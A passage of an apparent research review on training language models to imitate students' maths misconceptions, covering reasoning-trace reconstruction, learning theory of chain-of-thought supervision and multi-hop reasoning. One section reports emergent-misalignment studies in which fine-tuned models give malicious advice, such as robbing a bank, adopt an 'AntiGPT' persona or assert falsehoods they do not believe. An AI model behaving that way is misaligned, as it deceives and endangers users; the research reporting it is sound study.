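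Two filters then removed unsuitable traces. In the first, a language model rated how typical each mistake was for a seventh-grader. The model gave the lowest score to any trace that solved the problem correctly and then changed the answer for no reason. In one such trace, the pupil correctly works out that a packet held 10 spoons, then subtracts 6, a number that appears nowhere in the problem, to get 4.

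The second filter hid the end of the trace and had another model continue it. The trace passed if the continuation arrived at the observed wrong answer. Strong models often failed at this because they corrected the mistake. On 587 test solutions, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the student's answer 21.6% of the time, or 25.7% with examples in its prompt, and gave the correct answer about 70% of the time. Ikram and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to continue faulty solutions. It reached the student's answer 70.2% of the time and gave the correct answer only 4.6% of the time.

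Of the 26,584 traces Claude wrote, 67.3% got the top score for realism but only 42.9% passed the second filter. Ikram and colleagues conclude that a trace can look like a believable mistake without leading to the observed answer. The filter's errors probably explain part of the gap, since it fails on almost 30% of the solutions in the test set. If it rejects the same share of Claude's sound traces and passes no unsound ones, about 61% of the traces are sound (0.429 ÷ 0.702).

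The last step removed duplicates, leaving 3,453 traces for 1,848 problems, and 52.6% of those problems had at least two distinct explanations. In one problem, each bracelet takes 12 large beads and 24 small ones, and Caitlin has 264 of each. She can make 11 bracelets before the small beads run out. A student who answers 22 may have assumed the large beads run out first (264 ÷ 12) or divided all 528 beads by 24.

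The true number of distinct explanations is probably lower. Another problem asks how fast a driver must go to cover the last 90 miles in an hour, and three surviving traces explain the wrong answer of 60 mph. Two of them first reach the correct answer of 90 mph. One then replaces it with the driver's earlier speed, and the other divides it by 1.5 without a good reason. The realism filter should have removed both.

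MathDial's students are also simulated, and GPT-3.5 wrote their solutions. A trace that passes both filters could have led to the answer, but this doesn't prove that anyone reasoned that way. When several traces pass for one student's answer, at most one can be what that student did.

### Predicting real students' next mistakes

If a reconstruction captures how a student thinks, it should help predict the student's next wrong answer. *Tailoring Diagnostic Modeling to Individual Learners* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests this on the multiple-choice records of 1,361 students, without training any model. For each past mistake, a language model builds a tree of possible solutions. At each point it proposes the correct next step and two plausible errors, and a solution can also stop too early. The search favours solutions that end in the option the student chose and, to a lesser extent, solutions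 the model rates as realistic. The model then summarises the student's errors by topic and uses the summary to predict the student's next wrong answer.

One student answered that a connected planar graph with 6 vertices and 8 edges has 12 faces instead of 4. This fits a misremembered version of Euler's formula, $f=v+e-2$. For 7 vertices and 12 edges, that version gives 17, and a student who had earlier made the same mistake chose 17 when the researchers offered it as an option.

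With five language models, the method predicted undergraduates' errors in discrete mathematics about 10 to 13 percentage points better than the best alternative, reaching 40.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. In school mathematics the advantage was 1.5 to 5 points. The reconstructed reasoning may not explain all of the advantage. When Wu and colleagues matched past errors to the new question by wording instead of topic, the method still reconstructed the reasoning but lost nearly all of its advantage in discrete mathematics. They didn't test matching by topic without reconstructing the reasoning.

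They also gave each student in a small group new questions with three wrong options, one of which the method had generated for that student. When these students chose a wrong option, they chose the personal one 40% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from choosing at random.

### Real steps, artificial steps and no steps

None of these studies compares training on reconstructed steps with training on answers alone. The closest comparison comes from programming. In *Modeling Student Learning with 3.8 Million Program Traces*, Ross, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) used data from Pencil Code, a programming education site that stores each version of a program a student runs. They trained one model on these sequences, another on only the final programs, and a third on artificial sequences that build up to the final program through small additions.

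With the amount of training text held equal, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on real sequences wrote final programs more like the students' own than a model trained only on final programs. On BLEU, a measure of overlap in short runs of words, it scored 0.276 against 0.246 for students it had not seen before. A smaller model trained on artificial sequences wrote final programs less like the students' than one trained on real sequences, and its edits tracked the students' edits well only for small additions. Real students also delete code and move away from their goal before they reach it.

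The artificial sequences were crude, and the measures concern programming behaviour, so a careful reconstruction of a misconception might do better. Researchers could test this directly with MalruleLib. They could take wrong answers from its programs, have a model reconstruct the steps, and fine-tune separate models on the answers, the reconstructed steps and the true steps. Because the rule behind each answer is known, they could also count how often the reconstructed steps match it.

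### Keeping the misconception

A model can write convincing faulty steps and then abandon them. Do and colleagues measured this by giving simulated students three kinds of feedback. Let $F_T$ be the share of cases in which the model switches to the correct answer after feedback about its own misconception, $F_M$ the share after feedback about a different one, and $F_G$ the share after it learns only that the answer is wrong. Their *selective flip score* is

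$$\text{SFS}=F_T-\tfrac{1}{2}(F_M+F_G)$$

A student who changes the answer only when the feedback addresses the actual mistake would score close to 1, while a model that solves the problem again after any feedback scores close to 0. On problems from MalruleLib, Qwen3-4B changed its answer in 94%, 93% and 92% of cases and scored 0.01. Among the seven models, those better at solving the problems unaided scored lower.

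The prompt in this test gives the wrong answer but not the misconception behind it, so the model has to work out which feedback is relevant. In a second version, each model first wrote out the reasoning behind its wrong answer. The stronger models' reasoning was often coherent and matched the intended misconception, but their scores stayed low. Even with suitable steps in the conversation, they still solved the problem from scratch.

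Fine-tuning worked better. GPT-4o-mini wrote the training examples, in which the student corrects the answer after relevant feedback and otherwise defends it, keeps it or gets confused. Qwen3-4B's score rose by 0.555 on MalruleLib problems and 0.250 on Eedi questions, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose by 0.447 and 0.090. The examples teach a way of responding to feedback, and Do and colleagues didn't compare versions with and without the student's reasoning, so the gains can't be attributed to the reasoning steps.

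Koutcheme, Leinonen and Hellas found a similar contrast with real students' programs in *Teaching Language Models How to Code Like Learners*. They asked Qwen3-4B to predict a student's next few attempts at an assignment. Before fine-tuning, the model often jumped to a correct program while the student was still making mistakes, so it produced predictions for only 53% of the attempts. After fine-tuning on students' successive submissions, it produced predictions for 92%.

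Training a model to imitate students can also make it worse at other tasks. Sonkar, Liu and Baraniuk (2024), in *Student Data Paradox and Curious Case of Single Student-Tutor Model*, fine-tuned Vicuna, an open chat model, on the student's side of 648 biology tutoring conversations. The 7-billion-parameter version fell from 53.2% to 40.6% accuracy on ARC, a test of school science questions. Training on the tutor's side left it at 52.1%. Student and tutor turns may also differ in length and tone, so this comparison doesn't prove that the misconceptions caused the drop. When the researchers trained with special markers around each student turn, accuracy recovered to 45.5%. Labelling reconstructed steps as a student's work might therefore limit the harm, but probably wouldn't remove it.

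## What learning theory says steps add to answers

Worked steps could help a model learn a rule by giving information about which rule the demonstrator used, or by making the rule easier to find and carry out. Experiments with language models rarely separate these effects. Learning theorists can separate them by proving how many examples an ideal learner needs with and without the steps, then asking whether any practical algorithm can learn from the same number.

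### One rule applied many times

Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, introduced the model that most of this work uses. A *next-token generator* is a rule $f$ that takes a string of symbols and returns one more symbol. To answer a prompt $x$, it adds its output to the end of the string and starts again with the longer string, $T$ times in all:

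$$z_1=f(x),\quad z_2=f(xz_1),\quad\ldots,\quad z_T=f(xz_1z_2\cdots z_{T-1})$$

The last symbol, $z_T$, is the answer, and the symbols before it are the reasoning trace. A language model likewise uses the same parameters for every token it generates.

The learner can be any procedure that turns examples into predictions. It has a set $\mathcal{F}$ of candidate rules, one of which produced the data. Each training example contains a prompt and either the whole chain or only the last symbol. The theory calls the second case end-to-end supervision. In both cases, the learner is tested on predicting the last symbol for new prompts.

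In this theory, a prediction is correct if it matches the demonstrator. If the candidate rules include ordinary algebra and a faulty version that multiplies only one term in a bracket, the same guarantees apply to both. A learner trained on the faulty version succeeds when it makes the same mistakes. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect a misconception to be harder to learn than a sound rule of the same complexity.

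*Sample complexity* is the number of examples the learner needs to keep its error rate below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, whichever candidate is the true one and whatever the mix of prompts. If the set of candidates is finite, Joshi and colleagues prove that this many answers are enough:

$$m=\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|\mathcal{F}|+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

The learner only has to pick a candidate rule that reproduces every answer it has seen. The length of the chain doesn't appear in the formula, because running a rule for more steps doesn't increase the number of candidate rules.

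For infinite sets, theorists replace the count with the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs to which the candidates can assign every possible combination of yes and no. Rules of the form "yes if the number is above some cutoff" have a VC dimension of 1, because they can label a single number either way, but no cutoff gives yes for the smaller of two numbers and no for the larger. In ordinary yes-or-no learning, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to this dimension.

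### What a longer chain costs

Joshi and colleagues showed that, for a rule set of VC dimension $d$, the number of answers needed grows at most in proportion to $d\cdot T$, and that some rule sets need that many. With the chains visible, the number grows at most in proportion to $d\log T$. The number is smaller because the learner can see from $m$ visible chains what the rule did after $mT$ particular strings. If the chain is hidden and the symbols are 0 and 1, the rule could have passed through up to $2^T$ different strings on the way to each answer.

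Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, removed the remaining $\log T$ by showing that the number of visible chains needed doesn't depend on $T$ for any rule set with a finite VC dimension. Their proof breaks each chain into $T$ small examples of the same rule, such as "after this string, write this symbol". It shows that a few of the original chains, plus a little extra information, are enough to rebuild predictions that fit all the others. A predictor that fits a large sample but depends on only a few examples from it will probably work on new prompts too. The number of chains this takes depends on how complicated the rule is, and a longer chain only adds more examples of the same rule.

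The same proof covers a stricter test in which the learner must reproduce the whole chain. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) uses this test throughout and counts an output as wrong if any token is wrong. The stricter test is more relevant to a simulated pupil, because the pupil's written steps matter to a trainee teacher as much as the answer.

Hanneke and colleagues found that when a learner sees only the last symbol, the number of training examples it needs can grow with the number of steps $T$ at essentially any rate between constant and linear. Their construction uses a secret sequence of 0s and 1s. If the string so far matches the beginning of the secret sequence, the rule writes the sequence's next symbol, and otherwise it writes 0. Suppose $T=4$ and the sequence begins 00001011. The prompt 0 leads after four steps to the fifth symbol, so its answer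 is 1. The prompts 00, 000 and 0000 lead to the sixth, seventh and eighth symbols, which are 0, 1 and 1. These four answers are unrelated, so a learner that sees only answers has to see each one separately. A learner that sees the full chain from 0000, which is 1011, gets all four answers from one example.

With $T$ steps there are $T$ such unrelated answers, so the number of answers needed grows linearly. Hanneke and colleagues slow this growth by letting the secret sequence vary only at certain positions and fixing the rest at 0. If the free positions are spaced like the square numbers, a stretch of $T$ positions contains only about $\sqrt{T}$ of them, and the number of answers needed grows at that rate. They also prove that no single measure of a rule set, comparable to the VC dimension, can both identify the rule sets with slower-than-linear growth and bound that growth. Knowing that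 a rule takes 20 steps is therefore not enough to work out how much harder it is to learn from answers.

### How quickly steps eliminate a wrong rule

Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, measure the value of steps in a different way. They ask how long a wrong candidate can survive when it has to match the demonstrator's steps as well as the answers. For a wrong candidate $h$ and the true rule $h_*$, they define

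$$I(h)=-\ln\Pr\left[h\text{ and }h_*\text{ agree on both the steps and the answer}\right]$$

The *CoT information* at error level $\varepsilon$ is the smallest $I(h)$ among all candidates whose answers are wrong more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the time. In other words, it describes the bad candidate that is hardest to catch. The chance that a given bad candidate matches all of $m$ worked examples is at most $e^{-mI}$, where $I$ is the CoT information. Adding up these chances over a finite set of candidates shows that

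$$m=\frac{\ln|\mathcal{H}|+\ln(1/\delta)}{I}$$

worked examples are enough, where $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of candidates. With answers alone, $\varepsilon$ takes the place of $I$.

Suppose a wrong candidate gives a different answer from the demonstrator on 5% of problems, but differs somewhere in its steps or answer on 50%. It matches the demonstrator on $m$ answers with probability $0.95^m$ and on $m$ worked solutions with probability $0.5^m$. Getting this probability below 1% takes 90 answers or 7 worked solutions. With 1,000 such candidates, getting the chance that any of them matches on every example below 1% takes 225 answers or 17 worked solutions.

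Steps add nothing if they are unrelated to the rule that produces the answer, for example if every solver starts by copying out the question in the same way. At the other extreme, if the steps state the rule in full, one example is enough to learn it.

Altabaa and colleagues simulated two cases in between. One used small machines that read a string of ten symbols, move from state to state, and accept or reject the string at the end. Theory predicted that showing the sequence of states would cut the number of examples needed by a factor of about 600, and in the simulations the factor was between 100 and 1,000. Most of that benefit came from the early part of the sequence. The other case used a simple rule that depends on the last eight symbols and runs for 16 steps. Its chain was longer but the gain was far smaller, with a predicted factor of 6 and a measured factor of about 5.

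Algebra misconceptions look more like the second case, or an even weaker version of it. The second-term error and the division error give the same answer to 5x = 2(4x + 3) but different answers to most similar equations. If they gave the same answer to one equation in ten, three answers would leave a 0.1% chance of confusing them. One worked solution is enough to tell them apart with certainty, provided the number outside the bracket isn't 1, but that saves only two examples. Steps save many examples when wrong rules usually give the right answer, but a misconception usually gives a wrong answer wherever it applies.

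Supervising steps can also do harm. The guarantee that steps never hurt assumes that some candidate reproduces the demonstrator's steps exactly. Altabaa and colleagues describe a case in which one candidate gets every answer right but no candidate ever matches the steps. A learner that must match both steps and answers then has no basis for choosing the good candidate, while a learner that uses only the answers will find it. A pupil with a stable misconception but unpredictable written work could cause a mild version of this problem.

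### When the demonstrator is partly random

Pupils apply a misconception on some days and not on others, and language models choose their tokens with some randomness. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) extends the theory to generators that assign a probability to each next symbol. The learner must estimate the probability of the final symbol. Its error is its extra logarithmic loss compared with a predictor that uses the true probabilities, so it is closely related to the fine-tuning loss.

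In this setting even a full chain gives only one random draw from each intermediate step. At exactly the same accuracy, the number of answers needed can exceed the number of chains by an arbitrarily large factor. But if the learner that sees chains has to be somewhat more accurate, Doron-Arad and colleagues obtain a bound for every set of generators:

$$m_{\text{answers}}(\varepsilon)\le\frac{40\,T}{\varepsilon}\left(1+m_{\text{chains}}(\varepsilon/24)\right)$$

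This holds for $\varepsilon$ up to 1 and a success probability of two thirds. The factor of $T/\varepsilon$ is necessary for some sets of generators, but others need a smaller one. For one family, in which the next symbol depends on a weighted sum of the last $d$ symbols, learning from answers alone when chains have length $d^2$ takes only about $d$ times as many examples as learning from the full chains, ignoring logarithmic factors.

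The proof converts a learner that needs chains into one that needs only answers. If the chain learner needs $n$ examples, the new learner takes $n$ prompts with hidden chains, lists every way of filling in the missing symbols, and runs the chain learner on each version. One version contains the true chains, so at least one of the resulting predictors is probably good. The new learner then uses further answers to combine the predictors into one that does almost as well as the best. The list has about $2^{nT}$ entries, but the number of extra answers depends on the logarithm of that number, about $nT$.

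This result is encouraging about what can be learned in principle from answers alone, but the procedure is computationally infeasible. With 100 prompts and chains of 20 symbols, the learner would have to run $2^{2000}$ times.

### Rules that answers determine but training can't find

Training answers can contain enough information to identify an accurate program even when searching for it is impractical. There are about $2^{200}$ programs of 200 bits. By the formula for finite sets, about 2,800 answers are enough to pick a program that is right 90% of the time, with 95% confidence, even if it runs for a billion steps. But no known method can search through that many programs, and Joshi and colleagues point out that some may never finish running.

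They prove a similar gap for a much simpler set of rules, which compare a weighted sum of the last $d$ symbols with a threshold. About $d^2$ answers contain enough information to learn such a rule, whatever the length of the chain. If the chain is visible, each symbol in it gives one inequality that the weights must satisfy, and linear programming finds weights that satisfy them all. If the chain is hidden, no algorithm can learn these rules in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, assuming that certain circuits are hard to learn. That assumption follows from standard ones in cryptography, such as the difficulty of breaking RSA.

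Visible chains may lose this advantage if they come from several people. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) proves hardness results for the same kind of threshold rule when the training chains have such mixed sources. A practical example would be chains written by a class of pupils who reach the same answers by different methods.

Parity is the best-known example of a rule that is hard to find even though a few examples are enough to identify it. The rule depends on a secret set of $k$ positions in a string of $d$ bits, each worth $+1$ or $-1$, and the answer is the product of the bits in those positions. With $d=16$ and $k=8$, there are 12,870 possible sets. Any wrong set gives the right answer on exactly half of all inputs, so after 20 random inputs with their answers, there is only about a 1% chance that a wrong set still fits them all. Gaussian elimination, the usual method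 for solving systems of linear equations, finds the right set quickly.

Gradient training doesn't learn parity efficiently from final answers alone, because a guess with seven of the eight relevant positions right predicts the answer no better than a coin toss. The gradient therefore contains almost no information about which way to move. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, prove that if the number of relevant positions $k$ grows in proportion to the input length $d$, training on averaged gradients with tiny errors can't solve parity in any polynomial number of steps. They note that the result doesn't cover stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few examples at a time and can in principle solve parity in polynomial time.

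Kim and Suzuki then add intermediate products to the training target. For eight secret bits, the chain contains the products of four pairs, then the products of two pairs of those results, then the answer. Each line depends on only two earlier values, so the gradient identifies those two. A one-layer transformer learns the rule in a single update if it receives the correct earlier steps during training. If it has to build on its own steps, it learns in a few updates, as long as it can use extra data to check them.

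Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved the first positive result of this kind in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, for an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time. It covers every yes-or-no problem a computer can solve in polynomial time, provided the training data shows enough intermediate results and each depends on only a few earlier ones. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these problems cannot be learned efficiently from answers alone.

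Their proof also bounds the error at test time, when the network has to rely on its own earlier steps. The error rate of the final answer is at most the sum of the steps' error rates. If each of ten steps is wrong on 0.5% of problems, the answer is wrong on at most 5%.

A model may also have the right rule but be unable to apply it in a single step. Wies and colleagues cite an experiment in which accuracy at adding eight-digit numbers was about 35% without intermediate calculations and above 99% with them. Kim and Suzuki cite a proof that transformers of a fixed size can do basic arithmetic if they write out the steps but not if they answer directly, because each written step gives the network another pass over the problem. The proof is about problems that grow without limit, so it doesn't show whether an 8-billion-parameter model can solve a short equation without writing out the steps.

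### Scores for outcomes and scores for steps

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* proves that, under certain conditions, outcome rewards are statistically almost as good as process rewards for a learner that sees every step. With process rewards, the learner gets a separate score for each step, and with outcome rewards it gets only the total. The result seems to suggest that steps add little to answers, but it doesn't cover training in which the steps are missing.

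To fill in the missing scores, the learner looks for a scoring rule whose step scores add up to the observed totals. For attempts with $H$ steps, $n$ recorded attempts and a finite set $\mathcal{R}$ of possible scoring rules, the error in estimating how well a new policy (a way of choosing steps) would do is at most of the order of

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\ln(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $C$ measures coverage as the largest factor by which the new policy takes any step in any situation more often than the policy that produced the data. If many different attempts pass through the same situation, errors in the step scores before and after it can't cancel in all of them, even if they cancel in some and leave those totals correct.

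That argument requires situations to recur. Two algebra solutions might reach 5x = 30 by different routes, and the next step could depend only on that equation. But for a language model working token by token, the situation includes all the text so far, so different routes never lead to the same situation. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* acknowledges that coverage then essentially has to hold for whole attempts. If a new model is three times as likely as the old one to make the preferred choice at each of ten steps, it produces that complete attempt $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, times as often, which leaves the guarantee of very little use.

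### Could the length of the trace explain the algebra failure?

In the algebra experiment, models trained on up to 1,600 wrong answers stayed below 30% misconception accuracy. According to the bounds, that would have been plenty of data for a learner that knew the list of possible misconceptions. Liu and colleagues list 19, which makes 20 candidate rules with the correct procedure included. By the formula for finite sets, 120 answers are enough to learn which rule applies with 90% accuracy and 95% confidence. Even if a pupil could hold any combination of the 19 misconceptions, 324 answers would be enough.

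A language model doesn't start from that list. If the candidates are all possible settings of 8 billion 16-bit parameters, the same formula puts the number of examples needed at more than a trillion, with or without steps. The models clearly learned from far fewer worked examples, so pretraining and the first stage of fine-tuning must have made some rules much easier to learn than others. None of these theorems describes that preference, which could make the effective number of candidates small or large.

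Suppose that learning from answers does take $T$ times as many examples as learning from worked solutions. A short trace such as 5x = 4x + 6 followed by x = 6 has about a dozen tokens, and a longer one might have 30, so take $T$ to be 20. Then 1,600 answers are equivalent to 80 worked solutions. Several misconceptions were still at about 1% accuracy after 100 worked solutions, so a factor of 20 predicts a near-total failure to learn them from 1,600 answers. Misconceptions that needed 400 to 800 worked solutions would need 8,000 to 16,000 answers, and nobody has run an experiment with that many.

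The same factor doesn't explain the results for the misconception of dividing only one side of an equation. Llama learned it from only 100 worked solutions, so 1,600 final answers should have brought the model most of the way to learning it. Yet Liu and colleagues report that every misconception stayed below 30%. For this misconception at least, something other than a shortage of examples seems to be involved.

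Algebra is a much easier problem than parity because partial progress lowers the loss. A model that learns the misconception for one type of equation gives the predicted answer on all equations of that type. The hardness proofs for parity, which suggest that the difficulty could lie in the search, depend on partial progress not lowering the loss.

Carrying out the rule may be the bigger obstacle. The end-to-end learner in the theory finds a rule that gives the right answer after $T$ steps, and it can run all $T$ steps before it answers. A model fine-tuned on bare answers has to answer immediately, so it faces a harder task than the one the bounds describe. To check how much this matters, researchers could take a model that has already learned a misconception from worked steps and make it answer new equations without writing any steps. If it can no longer give the misconception's answers,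 then a model's failure to learn the misconception from answers alone is little evidence of how much those answers reveal about it.

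## Cases where final answers alone teach a systematic rule

Some models learn rules from answers alone and can put them into words. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the outputs of 19 simple functions, including x + 14, 4x and the remainder after division by 2. Each function had a random six-letter name. A typical training example gave the name and an input between −99 and 98, with the output as the target, so the model never saw a definition or any working. Eight of the functions also appeared in combinations, such as one function applied to the result of another.

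A model could do well on this task by memorising it, since each input for each function came up about 13 times. In the more telling tests, the model had to do things it had never practised, such as writing the function's definition in Python. About 65% of its definitions were right for x − 1, but none were right for x + 5, which it often defined as x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3. It could define most of the simple functions but struggled with those that multiply and then add, such as 3x + 2. In a separate run with constants of up to 1,000, the model could define even x + 883, which it had probably not seen often before. It could also name an input that would produce a given output.

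Combining functions was much harder. When the model had to apply one function to the result of another, and both had appeared in training only on their own, it beat the baseline by just 6 percentage points.

A model can also follow a rule without being able to state it. In another task, the model learned two functions at once, with no names to tell them apart. It predicted the training outputs almost perfectly, but did poorly when asked to pick the two functions from a list. A model has learned a misconception if it follows the wrong rule, so a model that can't describe its error may still have learned it.

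### Selecting a rule the model already has

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeated the functions experiment with the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. The model almost never passed the tests of whether it had learned the hidden function when they added matrices to every layer, but it usually passed, at least for 3x + 2, when they added them to a single early layer. They suggest that the smaller change left less room for overfitting.

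In the single-layer models, training amounted to adding roughly the same vector to the model's internal activations each time. Wang, Engels and colleagues also produced the same ability by training such a vector directly and adding it wherever the function's name appeared. They propose that the original model already has a representation of the function and circuits that use it, so the vector only has to connect the new name to that representation.

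If that is right, training on answers selects a procedure the model already has, which takes far less information than learning a new one. It would also mean that a failure to learn from answers can depend on the training method, so other training settings might have changed the result of the algebra study.

### Learning to be wrong in general

Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4o gave malicious answers on unrelated topics after fine-tuning on about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. They called this *emergent misalignment*. The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions Betley and colleagues picked out afterwards, but 6% on the 48 they had registered in advance.

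Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, showed that fine-tuning on wrong answers in areas other than code can also make a model broadly misaligned. They wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong responses. Every set of wrong responses caused broad misalignment, and the correct sets didn't. A model trained on bad car advice, for example, suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong responses caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. When correct and wrong responses were mixed, some misalignment appeared once 25% of the responses were wrong for health advice and 75% for code.

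Advice and code are longer than a bare answer, so they don't quite match final-answer supervision. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, with trivia questions and one-sentence wrong replies, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Madrid. The researchers also used mathematics, cooking and sports. They sorted the replies into five levels of wrongness and fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on each level. In mathematics, where the replies included a few lines of working, misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst. In all four areas, the less the model had believed the training answers before fine-tuning, the more misaligned it became, with correlations above 0.8 on one of the two sets of test questions.

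These models learned a systematic tendency to be wrong, but not a systematic error in the sense used for pupils. After training on false trivia, a model gives new false answers that are about as wrong as those in its training data. Nobody could predict which false answer it will give, because the training answers share no rule except that they are false. Being wrong in general is also easier to learn than a misconception about brackets, because almost any answer is wrong, while the misconception allows only one wrong answer to each equation.

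The fine-tuned models also kept the knowledge that their wrong answers contradicted, whereas a pupil with a misconception believes the wrong answer. When Villegas-Suarez and colleagues offered the true answer alongside a false one, the models still gave the true one a higher probability.

A second experiment suggests that the wording of the training data affects whether a model believes what it says. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues took 12 recent news events and trained models to assert a false outcome for each. They generated one set of training replies by instructing a model to assert the falsehood and another by describing a world in which it was true, then removed these instructions before training. Models trained on the second set generally believed the false outcome more, judging by a probe of their internal activations, and 11 of the 12 were less misaligned. Training on wrong answers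 alone may therefore teach a model to state a falsehood without believing it.

### What the models write when they reason

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features that people can try to interpret. One feature was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters in the original training text. Strengthening it made the normal model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. They conclude that the model had already learned many personas, and that training on wrong responses amplifies the bad ones because they make those responses more likely. This explanation is similar to the one for hidden functions, but with a persona instead of a function.

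They found the same effect in reinforcement learning, the other kind of final-answer supervision. The reasoning model o3-mini wrote its own reasoning and responses, and a grader rewarded inaccurate responses. The model became misaligned in several of the areas tested, even though a reward is a single number and carries much less information than a full target text. The original model's reasoning often said that it was ChatGPT. After retraining, the reasoning sometimes took on a "bad boy" persona or used the name "AntiGPT", although no example had shown the model such reasoning.

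Fine-tuning reasoning models on final answers alone can also misalign them. Schreiber and Goldstein report some results from a 2025 study of this by James Chua and colleagues. After training on bad medical advice, Qwen3-32B gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time, compared with 0% to 9% for the version with 8 billion parameters. Training on insecure code had no such effect, even on the larger model.

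*Conditional misalignment* (2026) tests models that behave badly mainly when the prompt resembles their training data. Including reasoning in the training data reduced this behaviour in one model but not in another. When the training prompt was repeated word for word, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time after training on responses without reasoning, and 3.1% after training on responses with it. For Qwen3-32B, the rates were 15% to 16% without reasoning and 17.0% with it. Written reasoning did not make the problem much worse in either model, whereas it did with algebra misconceptions.

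### How general the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the insecure-code result in GPT-4o and then tried 12 open models, training each twice. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters, were misaligned both times. Three others were misaligned once. However, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also found the effect in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, so some kinds of data can misalign smaller models too.

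The misalignment appeared late. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93% of its skill at writing insecure code after 8 of 40 training steps, while its answers to other questions were still normal. Those 8 steps covered about 1,000 examples, fewer than the largest answer-only set in the algebra study. A large model can therefore learn a consistent bad behavior from a fairly small number of responses, if it could already produce that behavior.

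Misalignment rates from different studies are hard to compare. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 27% to 35% for models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data, using its own test questions. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues found that these rates depend on the questions, the model that judges the answers and the cut-off for calling an answer misaligned. Two models with similar overall rates can also misbehave in very different ways.

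### Facts that a model knows but can't combine

The clearest failures come from questions that require two facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented 693 pairs of facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on all the separate facts in 30 wordings. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included the combined question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), answered both with the intermediate step and with only the final answer. They used the other 243 combined questions for testing.

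When the models could write out the intermediate step, as in "The person Russ is married to, Hay, was born in Showing", they mostly got the new questions right. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. For the two models where Balesni and colleagues could measure it, the loss on the right answers was about the same as on randomly shuffled answers. The models had learned both facts and had seen hundreds of combined questions with answers, but they still could not answer new ones without writing out the intermediate step.

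Balesni and colleagues then tried two ways to help the model combine the two facts, but neither worked. A model computes its answer in a series of layers, so it can use the second fact only if it has already retrieved the first. In one experiment, they therefore forced the model to store the first kind of fact in earlier layers. In another, they rewarded it for representing the spouse's name internally.

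Models beat chance at combining two facts when both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They also succeeded when one of the facts was real. For example, after learning that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, Llama could sometimes say who created that person's favourite language. It answered about 20% of such questions correctly. It knew the real facts only about 65% of the time, so it combined the two facts in roughly a third of the cases where it could.

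One possible reason is that the model learns the linking name in two unconnected roles. Training on Russ's marriage teaches it to produce "Hay" as an output, and training on Hay's birthplace teaches it to use "Hay" as an input. When the model writes the name down, the output becomes an input. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises supporting evidence from studies of models' internal activations, in which the first layers often retrieve the linking entity but later layers don't use it.

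If the two roles are the problem, examples that map each linking name to itself should help. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) found that adding them was enough for a small model to combine facts it had learned separately. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that these examples are necessary in a simplified setting, because without them the model represents the two roles in almost unrelated ways. The examples contain no worked solutions, so a model can fail because it lacks a connection that either reasoning steps or other data could supply.

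### More steps cost more data

Answer-only training can teach longer chains if there are enough training questions. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on facts about 500 invented people, linked by 20 relations such as "instructor" and "teacher". The models then had to answer questions like "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" directly, without writing out intermediate steps. With 20,000 training questions, they got 99.9% of new two-step questions right. To get at least 80% right, they needed 200,000 training questions for three-step questions and 2 million for four-step questions.

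The number of possible combinations explains most of that growth. With 20 relations to choose from at each step, there are 400 two-step combinations and 160,000 four-step ones. When Yao and colleagues fixed the first two relations and varied only the last two, the models learned four-step questions from the original 20,000 examples. An algebra misconception is more like this restricted case, because equations of one type always need the same operations in the same order. A long chain of steps is therefore less of an obstacle to learning than the growth suggests.

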